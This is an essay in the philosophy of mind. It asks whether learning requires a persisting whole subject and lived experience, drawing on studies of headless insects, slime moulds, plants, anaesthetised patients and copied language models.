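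A weak point in Bennett and Hacker's argument is that English applies some verbs to parts of the body. They accept that a leg can hurt and a stomach can digest food. Whether "learn" is like "hurt", or like "walk", which applies only to the whole person or animal, depends on usage, and usage varies. Pianists say that their fingers have learned a passage, and people say that the brain learns to ignore a ticking clock. Bennett and Hacker allow that speakers could adopt a secondary use of "conscious" for brains, which would depend on the primary use for people, although they see no point in it. "Learn" may already have such a secondary use. If so, their argument shows that the use for people is primary, but not that the use for parts is nonsense.

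*THIS → is Learning* (2011) takes the argument further. It analyses conversations in which a biochemist teaches laboratory techniques to a technician, and concludes that learning is public and that anything found in the brain only accompanies it. This conclusion fits a lesson at a laboratory bench much better than it fits the doodler who silently adds up four prime numbers, since that learner may never do or say anything about the result.

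### Egnor's book and Shallit's reply

In September 2018 the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor argued in *Can machines really learn?*, an article in Mind Matters, that machines don't learn. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence publishes Mind Matters and is part of the Discovery Institute, an American organisation best known for promoting intelligent design. The centre asks readers for support "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so it has a stake in Egnor's conclusion, but his argument should still be judged on its merits.

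Egnor imagines a teacher who writes a mathematics reference book and leaves the only copy on a classroom table. Students keep turning to the chapters they find hard, so the binding cracks there and the book increasingly falls open where they need it. The teacher can speed this up by cracking the binding on purpose or asking the bookbinder to use less glue. Use has made the book a better tool, but it has learned nothing, except in the way that new trainers "learn" the shape of a foot. Egnor thinks a computer differs from the book only in complexity, and that it is the computer's users who really learn.

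The example is more awkward for functional definitions than it looks. If the book's task is to fall open at a chapter the reader wants, and a term's use raises its success rate from 10% in September to 35% in December, then the book has learned by Mitchell's formula. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to think that improvement through experience is not enough for learning.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit, whom Egnor quotes in Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!*, replied that a computer must at least be able to make comparisons and act differently depending on the result. A book with a cracked binding, Shallit wrote, "isn't even close". That difference is real but may not be the one that matters, since a payroll program compares and branches without learning anything. A better reply would be that the binding reflects only which pages people opened, including those they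 opened by mistake. MENACE's operator added or removed beads according to whether a game went well, and nothing comparable corrects the book.

Shallit's other argument is stronger. Egnor had described machine learning as a process in which use reinforces some outcomes and suppresses others, and Shallit pointed out that human learning works by the same kind of process in the brain. In *Do either machines—or brains—really learn?*, Egnor answers with the mereological argument that changes in neural networks are necessary for learning, but the human being learns, not the brain. He adds that it is "just as much a fallacy" to say that machines learn.

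The last step doesn't follow. A brain is part of a person, but a computer is not part of its user, and a whole robot is not part of anything in the relevant sense. Bennett and Hacker think ascribing psychological attributes to computers is a different mistake from ascribing them to brains, because literally calculating takes a grasp of concepts and rules that computers lack. To exclude machines, Egnor needs the separate premise that only things with minds learn, which he draws from three definitions: learning is the acquisition of knowledge, knowledge is thought that corresponds to reality, and a mind is the ability to have thoughts, which are always about something. These definitions fit learning that the bridge is shut fairly well. They fit a puppy learning to walk on a lead less well, and they imply that the pupils with the ulcer textbook learned nothing from it.

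### Animals without the use of their brains

If only whole animals learn, removing part of an animal should affect whether it can learn. In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* (1962), Horridge tested cockroaches and locusts after removing their heads. These insects can still move because clusters of nerve cells called ganglia run along the underside of the body.

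Horridge suspended the insects in pairs. Whenever the first insect's foot dropped below a certain height, it received repeated shocks until it raised the leg. The second insect, wired in series with the first, got the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own foot was. Over about half an hour, the first insect held its leg up for longer and longer. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge rewired the pair so that each insect's leg controlled its own shocks. The first insects then received fewer shocks than the second, especially at the start of the retest. Both had received the same shocks before the retest, so fatigue or injury can't explain the difference. Horridge found similar results when training one leg and retesting another on a different segment, so the change wasn't confined to the leg that had received the shocks.

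ScienceAlert describes a newer experiment of the same design on mice whose spinal cords no longer exchanged signals with their brains. One mouse received a mild shock when its hind leg drooped, and its partner received shocks at random times. The first mouse came to hold its leg up. When the researchers swapped the roles a day later, the earlier training still made a difference.

Horridge concluded that the ganglia can associate a leg position with punishment. Bennett and Hacker would presumably object to this wording, but their own criterion is behaviour, which includes lifting a leg. The headless insect that lifts the leg was also there at the start of training, so it meets the demand for the same learner. The mouse is harder to describe. The sentence "The mouse's spinal cord learned to keep the leg up, but the mouse didn't learn anything" is surprising, but it seems to make sense, and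 it is a natural way to report that the rest of the animal took no part. If so, "learn" can apply to a part of an animal, at least when that part controls a piece of behaviour by itself.

### Cells that merge and divide

Single cells raise the opposite problem. Each one is a whole organism, but it may not remain one individual.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with many nuclei. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made 410 of them cross a small bridge of jelly every day to reach food. Some had bridges containing harmless doses of quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. On the first day, moulds on plain jelly set out after about an hour and crossed in another hour. Those facing quinine set out after two and a half hours and took four hours to cross. Over five days, their crossing speed doubled.

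This decline in response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation, and researchers class it among the simplest forms of learning. To rule out tiredness or dulled senses, Boisseau and colleagues tested moulds habituated to one repellent on a bridge containing the other. The moulds avoided it as strongly as untrained ones did. Habituation should also wear off once the stimulus stops. After two days on plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine again, while the caffeine group's avoidance of caffeine had only partly returned.

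Slime moulds can also fuse and be separated again. CNRS's *The blob can learn* (2016) reports that the same team habituated more than 2,000 moulds to salt, had another 2,000 cross bare bridges, and then let the moulds fuse in pairs. Pairs with only one habituated mould crossed salt as fast as pairs in which both were habituated. The team then separated some pairs after one hour and others after three. Moulds with no experience of salt ignored it if they had been joined to a habituated partner for three hours, but not if they had been joined for one. By three hours, a vein had formed between the two moulds.

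The inexperienced mould seems to satisfy both demands for having learned to ignore salt, since it existed beforehand, avoided salt then, and ignored it afterwards. People hesitate to call this learning because of how the change came about. Quanta Magazine (2018) points out that organisms can adapt without learning, and presents the transfer as a sign that more than adaptation is involved. But the transfer could equally suggest that the mould did not learn. According to *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, earlier experiments showed that habituation depends heavily on the mould absorbing and retaining the repellent. If some of the absorbed salt flowed through the vein, the inexperienced mould received salt rather than something the other mould had learned. It is also unclear whether the two moulds are one learner or two while they are joined.

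Division raises the same difficulty. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when jolted. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes an experiment in which a device jolted these cells once a minute until they habituated, meaning they stopped contracting. The researchers expected drugs that block the making of new proteins to prevent habituation, but the treated cells habituated faster. The results suggest that each jolt lets calcium into the cell, which activates an enzyme that chemically tags existing proteins. When a habituated cell divided, its daughter cells were habituated too. UCSF describes this as passing on knowledge. Yet neither daughter had itself reacted strongly and then stopped. It seems more accurate to say that they inherited the result of their parent's learning than that they learned.

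Claims that single cells can associate one thing with another are less secure. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) revisit the work of Beatrice Gelber, who in the 1950s repeatedly dipped a wire into cultures of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism. On every third training trial, she coated the wire with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. More cells later clung to the clean wire than before training, but there was no such increase among cells exposed only to a clean wire. Donald Jensen objected that bacteria in the water might have made the cells stick to surfaces in general. Gershman and colleagues think some criticisms of Gelber were misplaced. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes the wider evidence for associative learning in cells as "highly suggestive", but reports that other attempts with shock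 or heat failed.

Gelber found that the effect could last up to 12 hours, and noted that *Paramecium* can reproduce more than once in that time. Some of the cells in the later tests may therefore have been descendants of the trained cells. The culture retained the habit, but perhaps no single cell both acquired it and showed it at the end.

### The pea plants

The dispute about plants has been over whether the effect exists. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) grew pea seedlings in the dark, each at the foot of a Y-shaped tube. For three days, a small fan blew down one arm of the Y to signal where a blue light would shine. The light came from the fan's arm for half the seedlings and from the opposite arm for the others. On the fourth day, some seedlings got only the fan, placed so that a seedling following its signal would grow away from where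 the light had last been.

All 19 seedlings left undisturbed on that day grew towards where the light had last been. Of the seedlings that got the fan, 62 per cent in the first group grew towards it and 69 per cent in the second grew away from it, as expected from their training. With only 13 seedlings in each group, that is 17 out of 26, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in twelve. The result is impressive mainly by comparison with the undisturbed seedlings. In a second experiment, most seedlings again responded to the fan as trained, but only if their training had taken place during daytime by their internal clocks.

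Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the procedure with more plants. An observer who didn't know how each plant had been treated recorded the direction of growth. The fan had no significant effect in either condition (61 trained plants against 60 controls in one, 42 against 40 in the other). The control plants also failed to grow reliably towards the last light. Markel had suggested that a fan might merely disrupt growth towards light, in which case plants with a fan would grow at random and the others towards the light, roughly as in the original study.

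Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that if the light didn't reliably attract the plants, they could not have learned to use a signal for it. They suspected that light had leaked between mazes placed too close together. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, conceded that the weak response made learning harder to detect and that the closer spacing let in more background light. But each maze's own lamp supplied most of its light, and Markel found the original result more surprising. In another plant, bending has barely begun after an hour of light from one side, and the peas had also received hours of light from the opposite side.

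The failed replication leaves little reason to believe that peas learn by association. *Debunking a myth* reports that no earlier positive result on associative learning in plants had been replicated either. This dispute is about lamps and sample sizes, although *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* suggests that disputes over plant intelligence are mostly about wording. Neither side objects that a pea is not the kind of thing that can learn, and both assume that the seedling in the maze on the fourth day is the same one that was there on the first.

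### Species and organisations

Suppose ten bacteria in a million resist a drug. The drug kills the others, and the ten multiply until there are a million again. A newspaper might report that the bacteria have learned to resist the drug, although no bacterium has changed. Boisseau and colleagues note that some researchers call it learning when bacteria come to anticipate changes in their surroundings, while others prefer "adaptation" because in most such experiments the change took many generations. Markel likewise distinguishes instincts shaped by evolution from behaviour that an individual develops in its lifetime.

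The requirement that a learner persist can't alone explain this reluctance. The species existed throughout, and it survives the drug better because of what happened to it. The newspaper's sentence is easier to accept than it should be because the plural "the bacteria" may refer to the population, which changed, or to its members, none of which did.

Organisations also outlive their members, but people readily say that organisations learn. Imagine an airline that needs 40 minutes to prepare a plane for its next flight. Over ten years its crews find out what causes delays and rewrite the checklist, and the time falls to 25 minutes. By then everyone who worked there at the start has left. It would be natural to say, "The airline learned to do it in 25 minutes, but nobody there now was there at the start." The airline counts as the same company, whoever its staff are, because it has continued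 to exist legally and to operate.

"The airline learned to do it in 25 minutes, but nobody in it ever learned anything" is much odder. If the company had got faster only by dismissing slow crews, without anyone finding anything out, the case would resemble that of the bacteria, and people would be less inclined to call it learning. A group apparently can't learn unless its members learn something, though no member has to learn everything the group does. A hospital can learn of a faulty pump when a nurse files a report, even if the head of the hospital doesn't know about it.

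### What the learner is in a machine

When someone says that an AI system has learned to translate Icelandic, several things could be the subject that learned. The training procedure is a poor candidate, although engineers call it a learning algorithm, because it is the same at the end of training as at the beginning and has not become better at anything. It resembles a teaching method more than a pupil. In MENACE, it corresponds to the rule for adding and removing beads.

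The weights do change, but as a list of numbers they can't persist through training, because a list with different numbers is a different list. Someone who says "the weights changed" must be thinking of them as places that hold different numbers at different times, like MENACE's matchboxes. Those places persist, but they don't translate anything. A file of weights on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it, so it is related to translating much as an engine is related to flying.

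The model, meaning the whole network with its fixed layout of layers and whatever weights it has at the time, is a better fit for a subject that persists. Training takes it from being unable to translate a sentence to being able to. It remains the same model because each version comes from the one before, much as a law remains the same law while a parliament amends it.

People who use a chatbot, though, deal with a running copy of the model. A company starts many such copies after training, and their weights normally stay fixed, so a running copy was never ignorant of Icelandic. It can pick up something from a conversation, such as the name of the user's sister, but it may not last through that conversation. Services commonly resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message, and a different computer may handle each one. One copy may then read the sister's name and another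 use it a minute later. Only the text has lasted from one message to the next, so if anything has learned the name, it is the system as it operates in that conversation.

The company that built the model also persists, and it learns a good deal, for instance which training methods work. But its learning is not the model's. A company can train a model to translate Icelandic when none of its staff speak a word of the language, and nobody would say that the company had learned Icelandic. (How far the engineers' efforts count as the model's own part in learning is a question about agency.)

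### The copied model

Suppose engineers train a model on one computer for a week, and its score on a test of 100 Icelandic sentences rises from 4 to 81. They copy the trained model's file to a second computer and run it there. The copy also scores 81, although no training has taken place on that machine. Has the copy learned Icelandic?

If "the copy" means the program now running on the second computer, it hasn't learned Icelandic. Like *Stentor*'s daughter cells, it had the ability from the start, and its score never rose. Yet "The copy didn't learn Icelandic" is misleading, because it suggests that the copy can't translate. "The copy never had to learn Icelandic" is more natural, as one might say of an inborn ability.

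If "the copy" means the model, of which there are now two copies, then it did learn Icelandic, last week on another machine. Similarly, a reader holding a copy of a book's second edition can truly say "This book has been revised", even if nobody has altered that copy since it was printed, because the reader means the work.

The second computer is a third possibility. It existed all along, and it couldn't translate Icelandic on Monday but can by Tuesday. It meets both demands, but people would say that somebody installed the ability, not that the computer learned it. So whether a persisting subject has learned an ability also depends on how it gained it. The same doubt arises about a person who gets knowledge from a pill or an implant, where it bears on whether learning requires lived experience.

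With large models, it is doubtful that even the program on the first computer is a learner in the plain sense, because no single running program has to go through the whole training. Developers usually divide the work among many processors, which handle different examples and pool their corrections, and if a machine fails they restart from a saved file. The model lasts through the training, but only in the sense in which it can have many copies, so the copy on the second computer has as good a claim to be that model as the one on the first.

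This way of counting works while the copies stay alike. If engineers train the second copy on Faroese and leave the first alone, "the model learned Faroese" is true only of the second, so anyone describing what the model has learned must specify which version they mean.

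## Whether learning requires lived experience

The second computer got its Icelandic from a copied file. It existed before and after the change and gained an ability, but people would hesitate to say that it learned anything. This may be because it had no experience of Icelandic, which could mean two things.

A doctor who says "I know this disease from experience" may have treated 200 patients with it, or may have had it. In the first case, experience is a source of evidence, meaning contact with things that bear on what the doctor came to know. In the second, it is lived experience, an episode the doctor consciously underwent. Burning a finger on a stove provides both, since it hurts and shows that the stove is hot. But either can occur without the other. A weather station records evidence about the wind, presumably without any lived experience, and someone who dreams of a shark attack has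 a lived experience but gets no evidence about sharks.

The cancellation test gives different results for the two senses. "Ana learned Italian, but nothing she ever met had anything to do with Italian" is close to a contradiction. "Ana learned the tune, but she was fast asleep whenever it played" is surprising but understandable. Companies have long sold recordings that they claim teach languages during sleep, and people usually complain that the recordings don't work, not that the claim makes no sense.

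### Pills, implants and blows to the head

In *LOT 2* (2008), the philosopher Jerry Fodor contrasted learning a concept with getting one from a surgical implant, a pill or a blow to the head. A child who learns the concept of a cow by meeting cows has had evidence of what the concept applies to. A blow to the head might conceivably leave someone with the same concept, but it would provide no evidence about cows.

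Fodor's examples involve luck, and a well-designed pill is a harder case. Suppose a company maps the brains of Italian speakers and makes a pill that builds the same connections in anyone who takes it. Ana takes one on Monday and speaks good Italian on Tuesday. She speaks Italian because of the company's design, not by luck, and if it had mapped Faroese speakers she would now speak Faroese. Even so, "Ana learned Italian overnight" doesn't sound literally true. The reason seems to be that Ana didn't use her own capacity to take in information, since she didn't hear, read or work out a word of Italian. If the pill had instead contained a tiny loudspeaker and she had picked up Italian from its lessons, few people would object to saying she learned it.

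Even if Ana lay awake all Monday night and felt every connection form, she still wouldn't have learned Italian. So people's reluctance to say that someone can learn from a pill isn't evidence that learning requires lived experience.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

Fodor thought that his contrast, together with a point about hypotheses, showed concept learning to be impossible. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reconstruct the argument before rejecting it. Spelled out with Fodor's own example, the concept "green or triangular", it goes roughly like this:

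1. To learn a concept is to find out from evidence what it applies to, and the only way to do that is to form a hypothesis and test it.
2. Someone learning "green or triangular" must therefore test the hypothesis that the concept applies to whatever is green or triangular.
3. Nobody can test that hypothesis without being able to think of things as green or triangular.
4. Anyone who can think of things that way already has the concept.
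5. So testing the hypothesis cannot be how the learner came to have it.
6. Any other way of getting it would be like the pill, and would not be learning.

If all six steps hold, nobody has ever learned a concept.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe three versions of Fodor's argument, the last from 2008. In 1975 Fodor argued that learning can't increase the total range of what a mind can express, much as writing a program in Python can't increase what Python can express. In 1981 he added that most concepts with a one-word name aren't made of simpler concepts, so nobody could assemble them, and nearly all of them must be innate, notoriously including the concept of a carburettor. The 2008 version applies even to concepts that obviously have parts, but it no longer implies that they are all innate. Fodor suggested that people learn a stereotype of,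 say, doorknobs from examples, and the brain then supplies the concept through a purely biological process that involves no reasoning.

### The replies

Margolis and Laurence make two objections to the argument. Against the claim that testing presupposes the concept, they describe a dancer who has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She builds up a description of the sequence by watching her classmates, and watches again to correct her mistakes. Eventually only one move is missing, and on the last viewing she realizes that she has to "cast up" just before the final turn. She is then already sure what the whole sequence is, although she hasn't yet put it together in her mind. She therefore has the evidence before she has the concept, so the process isn't circular.

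A less confident dancer might put the sequence together first and check it afterwards. Margolis and Laurence offer several answers for that case, the simplest being that learning takes time. She acquires the concept partway through and finishes learning it when she confirms that it fits the dance. Fodor's circularity argument requires acquiring the concept and learning it to end at the same instant.

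They also deny that learning has to involve hypotheses. Nobody learns a telephone number by guessing what it might be and looking for confirmation. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time acquires the concept of a black swan, and a student can acquire the concept of a valid argument from a lecturer's definition. These cases differ from brain surgery because the learner gets information from the surroundings through the normal working of perception or understanding of language. The learner doesn't need to recognize the evidence as evidence, as long as the process reliably reflects how things are.

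The dancer already had concepts for all eight moves, so her case doesn't show how anyone learns a concept that isn't built from simpler ones. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Laurence and Margolis have sketched an answer for natural kinds such as dogs, but consider the problem unsolved. In their sketch, children's tendency to sort things by shape prompts a new concept.

In their own reply, Rule and Piantadosi say they think it unlikely that people have any theoretical expressive power left to gain, so learning needn't add any. But memory and time are limited, and a newly assembled concept can make thoughts practical that were previously too cumbersome. (Someone who already has the concept of a prime number can follow a proof that they would lose track of if they had to spell out the definition at every step.) They also argue that even concepts that seem simple have internal computational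 structure, possibly made of parts that are not themselves concepts. If so, a mind could build such a concept without having used it beforehand. Finally, they treat having a concept as a matter of degree, which they measure with tools from information theory.

Fodor counts a person as having a concept as soon as the person can think the corresponding thought. That doesn't mean the person already has every concept they could think with the right prompting, just as knowing the alphabet doesn't mean knowing every word it can spell. Rule and Piantadosi mention *fierljeppen*, a Dutch sport in which competitors jump onto a pole standing in a canal, climb it as it tips, and try to land as far away as possible on the other side. Most readers could have assembled that description from ideas they already had, but they have still just learned what fierljeppen is.

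Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, objects to Fodor's division of causes into those that follow the steps of an inference and those that are merely brute. One counterexample is a small cart that rolls from the edge of a tree stump to its centre. A thermometer on the cart detects the slight difference in temperature between light and dark rings, and a counter clicks once for each pair of rings, so the final count is the tree's age. The cart draws no inference, but its result is not an accident, because the mechanism responds to the features of the stump that carry information about age. Antony calls this "intelligible" causation.

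Antony then applies the idea to a toddler who bumps his head on a bunk bed and acquires the concept of a bump. If the jolt happened to rearrange his brain in a way that produced the concept, the cause was brute, and it could as easily have produced the concept of a doorknob. If he acquired the concept because he felt the bump, the cause was intelligible. The bump and the resulting concept are the same in both cases, but only in the second does the process use the information the bump provided.

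Antony reserves "learning" for processes that mirror an inference, and so agrees with Fodor that the toddler does not strictly learn the concept. Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, points out that psychologists and ordinary speakers both use the word more broadly than Fodor does. In one experimental task, people learn to answer "XOL" when they see "WEV", which involves no hypothesis. Weiskopf proposes that a change is learning if it is psychological, responds appropriately to the environment, lasts a relatively long time, and improves an ability or supplies a new one. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient, not as necessary, and does not include consciousness among them.

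### Learning by inference alone

People also learn things by thinking, so it is doubtful that every piece of learning needs its own outside evidence. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2020) uses "ex nihilo", Latin for "from nothing", to describe learning by reasoning from what one perceives, already knows and is interested in. In its example, Herman, who knows almost no astronomy, is lying beside a campfire when a silent light crosses the sky. It is too fast for a high-flying jet, and if such lights were alien spacecraft, the newspapers would be full of them, so he concludes that it is a satellite. When he sees a second, he reasons that his patch of ground is nothing special, so there must be a great many satellites.

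"From nothing" is an exaggeration, since Herman did see the lights. The doodler who adds up the first four primes is a purer case, because nothing new came in from outside. (English speakers might prefer to say that the doodler "worked it out", but "learned" is not wrong.) Learning does not require contact with the thing learned about, but what a person learns must come from something that supports it, whether an observation, a teacher's word or a calculation, and through the learner's own ability to use that support.

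Bringsjord and colleagues set a much higher standard. They hold that genuine learning must produce knowledge, which they define as a true belief that the learner can justify with an argument open to inspection. They conclude that most of what computer scientists call learning does not qualify. Their standard would also exclude the puppy that learns to walk on a lead. They allow that the statistical methods might be said to produce knowledge of how to do things, which is enough for "learn to" in ordinary English.

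The cases of Herman and the doodler show that learning can happen with very little input. But since both were wide awake, their cases can't show whether learning can happen without consciousness.

### Rules that people cannot state

The best-known experiments on learning without awareness use an artificial grammar, which is a set of rules about which letter may follow which. The psychologist Arthur Reber developed the method in the 1960s. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* describes the standard procedure. Participants memorize meaningless strings of letters without knowing that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules, but not what the rules were, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. Participants typically do better than chance, though they can say almost nothing about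 the rules.

Critics doubt that these participants learned any rules. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* explains the objection with the string NVJTVJ. The string contains the pairs NV, VJ, JT and TV, and someone who has become familiar with such pairs will tend to accept new strings that contain them. Rule learning and familiarity with chunks are hard to tell apart in experiments with finite-state grammars, because the permitted chunks capture most of what the rules require. Other participants may compare a new string with ones they remember. Both sides have produced credible experiments.

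One answer to the critics is to use grammars in which letters far apart in a string depend on each other, so that recognizing familiar pairs doesn't help. In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, participants became sensitive to such dependencies. The researchers tested in two ways whether this knowledge was conscious. When participants were asked to pick the string that broke the pattern, which should be easy for anyone who knows which one it is, they were still quite likely to pick the one that followed it. They also tended to choose correctly when they thought they were guessing. The researchers found a little conscious knowledge and a good deal of unconscious knowledge. However, the learning does not show up on every measure. The three reaction-time experiments in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* did not reveal any.

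Even if all these experiments had succeeded, they would show only that people can learn something without being aware of what they have learned. The participants still consciously saw each letter. The chunk dispute is about what they learned, but on either theory it is natural to say "they learned which strings look right, though they couldn't say why."

### Conditioning in unresponsive patients

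Conditioning, which changes a response by pairing stimuli, allows a more direct test. In eyeblink conditioning, a tone comes before a puff of air to the eye, and after enough pairings people blink at the tone. *Effects of OEF/OIF-Related Physical and Emotional Co-Morbidities on Associative Learning* distinguishes two procedures. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, and both end together. In trace conditioning, a silent gap, usually of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, separates the tone from the puff, so the brain has to link the two across that gap.

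Whether this kind of learning requires awareness seems to depend on the gap. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* summarizes earlier work in which healthy volunteers acquired the delay response without realizing that the tone predicted the puff, but acquired the trace response only if they realized this. Delay conditioning is therefore good evidence that people can learn a connection without being conscious of it, though these volunteers were also awake and could hear the tone.

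Tristán Bekinschtein and colleagues used the trace procedure with patients who had severe brain injuries. Some were in a vegetative state, opening their eyes but showing no sign of awareness, and others were minimally conscious, showing slight or intermittent signs. Patients who could report nothing still came to tense the muscles around the eye in anticipation of the puff. How much they learned was related to how far their cortex had wasted, and was a good indicator of whether they would recover. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol showed no such learning.

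Bekinschtein's team took these patients' learning as a sign that some of them might be partly conscious, because trace conditioning seems to require awareness in healthy people. *The Trace Conditional Learning of the Noxious Stimulus in UWS Patients* follows the same reasoning, using skin response and heart rate variations to look for traces of consciousness in unresponsive patients. The inference depends on trace conditioning requiring awareness, but other researchers have reported it under anaesthesia and during sleep. If those reports are right, a patient can pass the test without being conscious. Either way, the same result can't prove both that a patient is conscious and that unconscious patients learn.

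The headless cockroaches that learned to hold up a leg may be a clearer case, since few people would suppose that a headless insect has conscious experiences. That judgement rests on intuition, though, because a cockroach cannot report whether it has any.

### Recordings under anaesthesia

Researchers have tested whether people can learn under general anaesthesia, when they are, as far as anyone can tell, unconscious. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on knowledge that people are not aware of having, describes an early study by Levinson of ten surgical patients. While each patient was under anaesthetic, the anaesthetist announced that the patient's lips were much too blue and that more oxygen was needed. A month later, under hypnosis, four patients repeated the words almost exactly and another four vaguely remembered someone talking. The survey notes several flaws in the study,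 above all its reliance on hypnosis, which researchers have since largely abandoned as a test of memory.

*Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from patients having part of the temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. Partway through the operation, the surgeons paused for half an hour and inserted a fine probe into the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, to record hundreds of nerve cells at once. Three patients heard a series of short tones, of which one in five was an "oddball", higher or lower than the rest. For two of them, the team balanced the tones so that it could separate a cell's response to a tone's pitch from its response to the tone being unusual.

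A computer program then used the recordings to classify each tone as an oddball or not. It was right 52 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The oddballs became easier to identify over the roughly ten minutes of tones, which suggested learning. Meanwhile, the cells' activity became less informative about which of the two tones had played, as if the response had shifted from the sound to its rarity.

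The journal's referees accepted that the data were remarkable but objected to the word "learning". One observed that the pattern is so simple that a listener would grasp it almost as soon as they heard the first rare tone, so it was unclear why learning it should take ten minutes. The depth of anaesthesia might instead have drifted during the recording, or the probe might have lost some cells and picked up others. A second referee called the claim an overinterpretation. The team removed the word from the title, and the paper appeared as *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (2026). The first referee replied that replacing "learning" with "plasticity" did not solve the problem, and noted that when the two patients were considered separately, the oddball effect was statistically significant in only one. Both referees were satisfied after further revisions.

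The referees asked whether the change came from the tones or from something else, such as the drug. That question distinguishes learning from the effect of Fodor's pill. None of the objections was that an unconscious person can't learn. The popular reports also used the verb "learn", with no sign that readers might find it contradictory. Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* describes the hippocampus as continuing to listen and learn in fully anaesthetized patients.

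Other patients in the study heard podcasts. The firing of their cells carried information about whether a word was a noun, what sort of thing it meant, and which words were coming next. The published version raised the number of these patients from two to four and added ten people who had listened to the same podcasts awake, whose results looked similar. These findings bear on learning less than the tone results do, because the patients already knew English and their brains were probably using what they had learned years earlier.

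Scientific American adds that the patients remembered none of the sounds. They were under surgical anaesthesia throughout, and a monitor tracked its depth. This is better evidence that they were unconscious than their lack of memory, since people can forget things they were aware of. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* cautions that the findings come from one kind of anaesthesia and one region of the brain.

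Animal studies suggest the same, with a complication. *Olfactory bulb encoding during learning under anesthesia* concludes that the mammalian brain can support some forms of learning under anesthesia. But in *Effects of Propofol General Anesthesia on Olfactory Relearning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2016) exposed rats to a new smell under propofol and found that the rats were later worse at learning about that smell while awake. The researchers describe the smell as "learned under anesthesia". The rats evidently retained something about it, but by Mitchell's formula a change that only makes an animal worse at a task would not count as learning that task, and many speakers would also hesitate to call it learning.

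These studies make it plausible, but not certain, that a person can learn something simple while unconscious. Researchers on every side treat this as a question to settle by experiment, which matters more to the meaning of "learning" than the findings do.

### What only experience can teach

Some things do seem impossible to learn without consciousness. In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has used black-and-white books and television to learn every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see red. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical, although he later gave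 up that conclusion.

David Lewis agreed that Mary learns something, but denied that it is a fact, such as Jackson's *that* seeing red is like this. In "What Experience Teaches" (1988), he argued that she gains abilities, learning *how to* recognize red by sight, remember seeing it and imagine it at will. Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption that she learns anything. If Mary really knew everything physical about colour, he argued, nobody could fool her on her release with a blue banana, because she would work out from her own reactions that it was the wrong colour. Dennett fairly warns that it is hard to imagine knowing everything, but working out that a banana is blue may not be the same as having known all along how blue would look.

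Lewis doubted that having an experience is the only possible way to know what it is like. Sufficiently precise neurosurgery could in principle produce the same change in Mary that seeing the tomato does. If surgeons did this while she was unconscious, she would wake in her grey room able to imagine red. She would then know what red looks like, but it would be odd to say that she had *learned* it, for the same reason as with the Italian pill. Lessons can't supply this knowledge and surgery doesn't count as learning, which leaves little apart from seeing something red. So lived experience may be required for learning what something is like, even though it isn't required for knowing it.

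A possible exception comes from David Hume, who thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade. That person would have learned what the shade looks like without seeing it, but only by drawing on a great deal of lived experience of other blues.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), applies this to decisions. Someone who has never tasted a durian, a tropical fruit, can't know what it will be like, and the same is true of having a first child, where much more is at stake. Paul argues that people therefore can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how good it would be for them. A critic might reply that prospective parents can learn a lot from other parents, such as how tired and how happy they tend to be. That is true, and a childless person can also learn from a book what parenthood involves,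 but in ordinary speech it would sound odd for them to say they had learned from it what being a parent is like.

Whether learning requires lived experience depends on what is learned. People who learn *what it is like* to do something must normally have done it or something close to it. The same requirement doesn't apply to learning that a bridge is shut, or to learning to blink at a tone.

### What "experience" means in machine learning

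The E in Mitchell's formula stands for experience, and most of a language model's experience is text. Training on text resembles reading, and differs from taking the pill, in that what changes in the learner depends on what the text contains.

Suppose a model in training reaches the words "The capital of Iceland is" and gives "Reykjavik" a 20 per cent chance of coming next, "Oslo" 50 per cent and all other continuations 30 per cent. The text continues with "Reykjavik". Under the usual training rule, the push on a candidate's score is 1 minus its probability if it came next, and minus its probability if it didn't. The push is therefore +0.8 for "Reykjavik" and −0.5 for "Oslo", and the procedure computes how to shift each weight to move the scores in those directions. If the text had continued with "Oslo", the pushes would have been +0.5 for "Oslo" and −0.2 for "Reykjavik". A different sentence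 would thus have left different weights, for a reason related to what the sentence was about.

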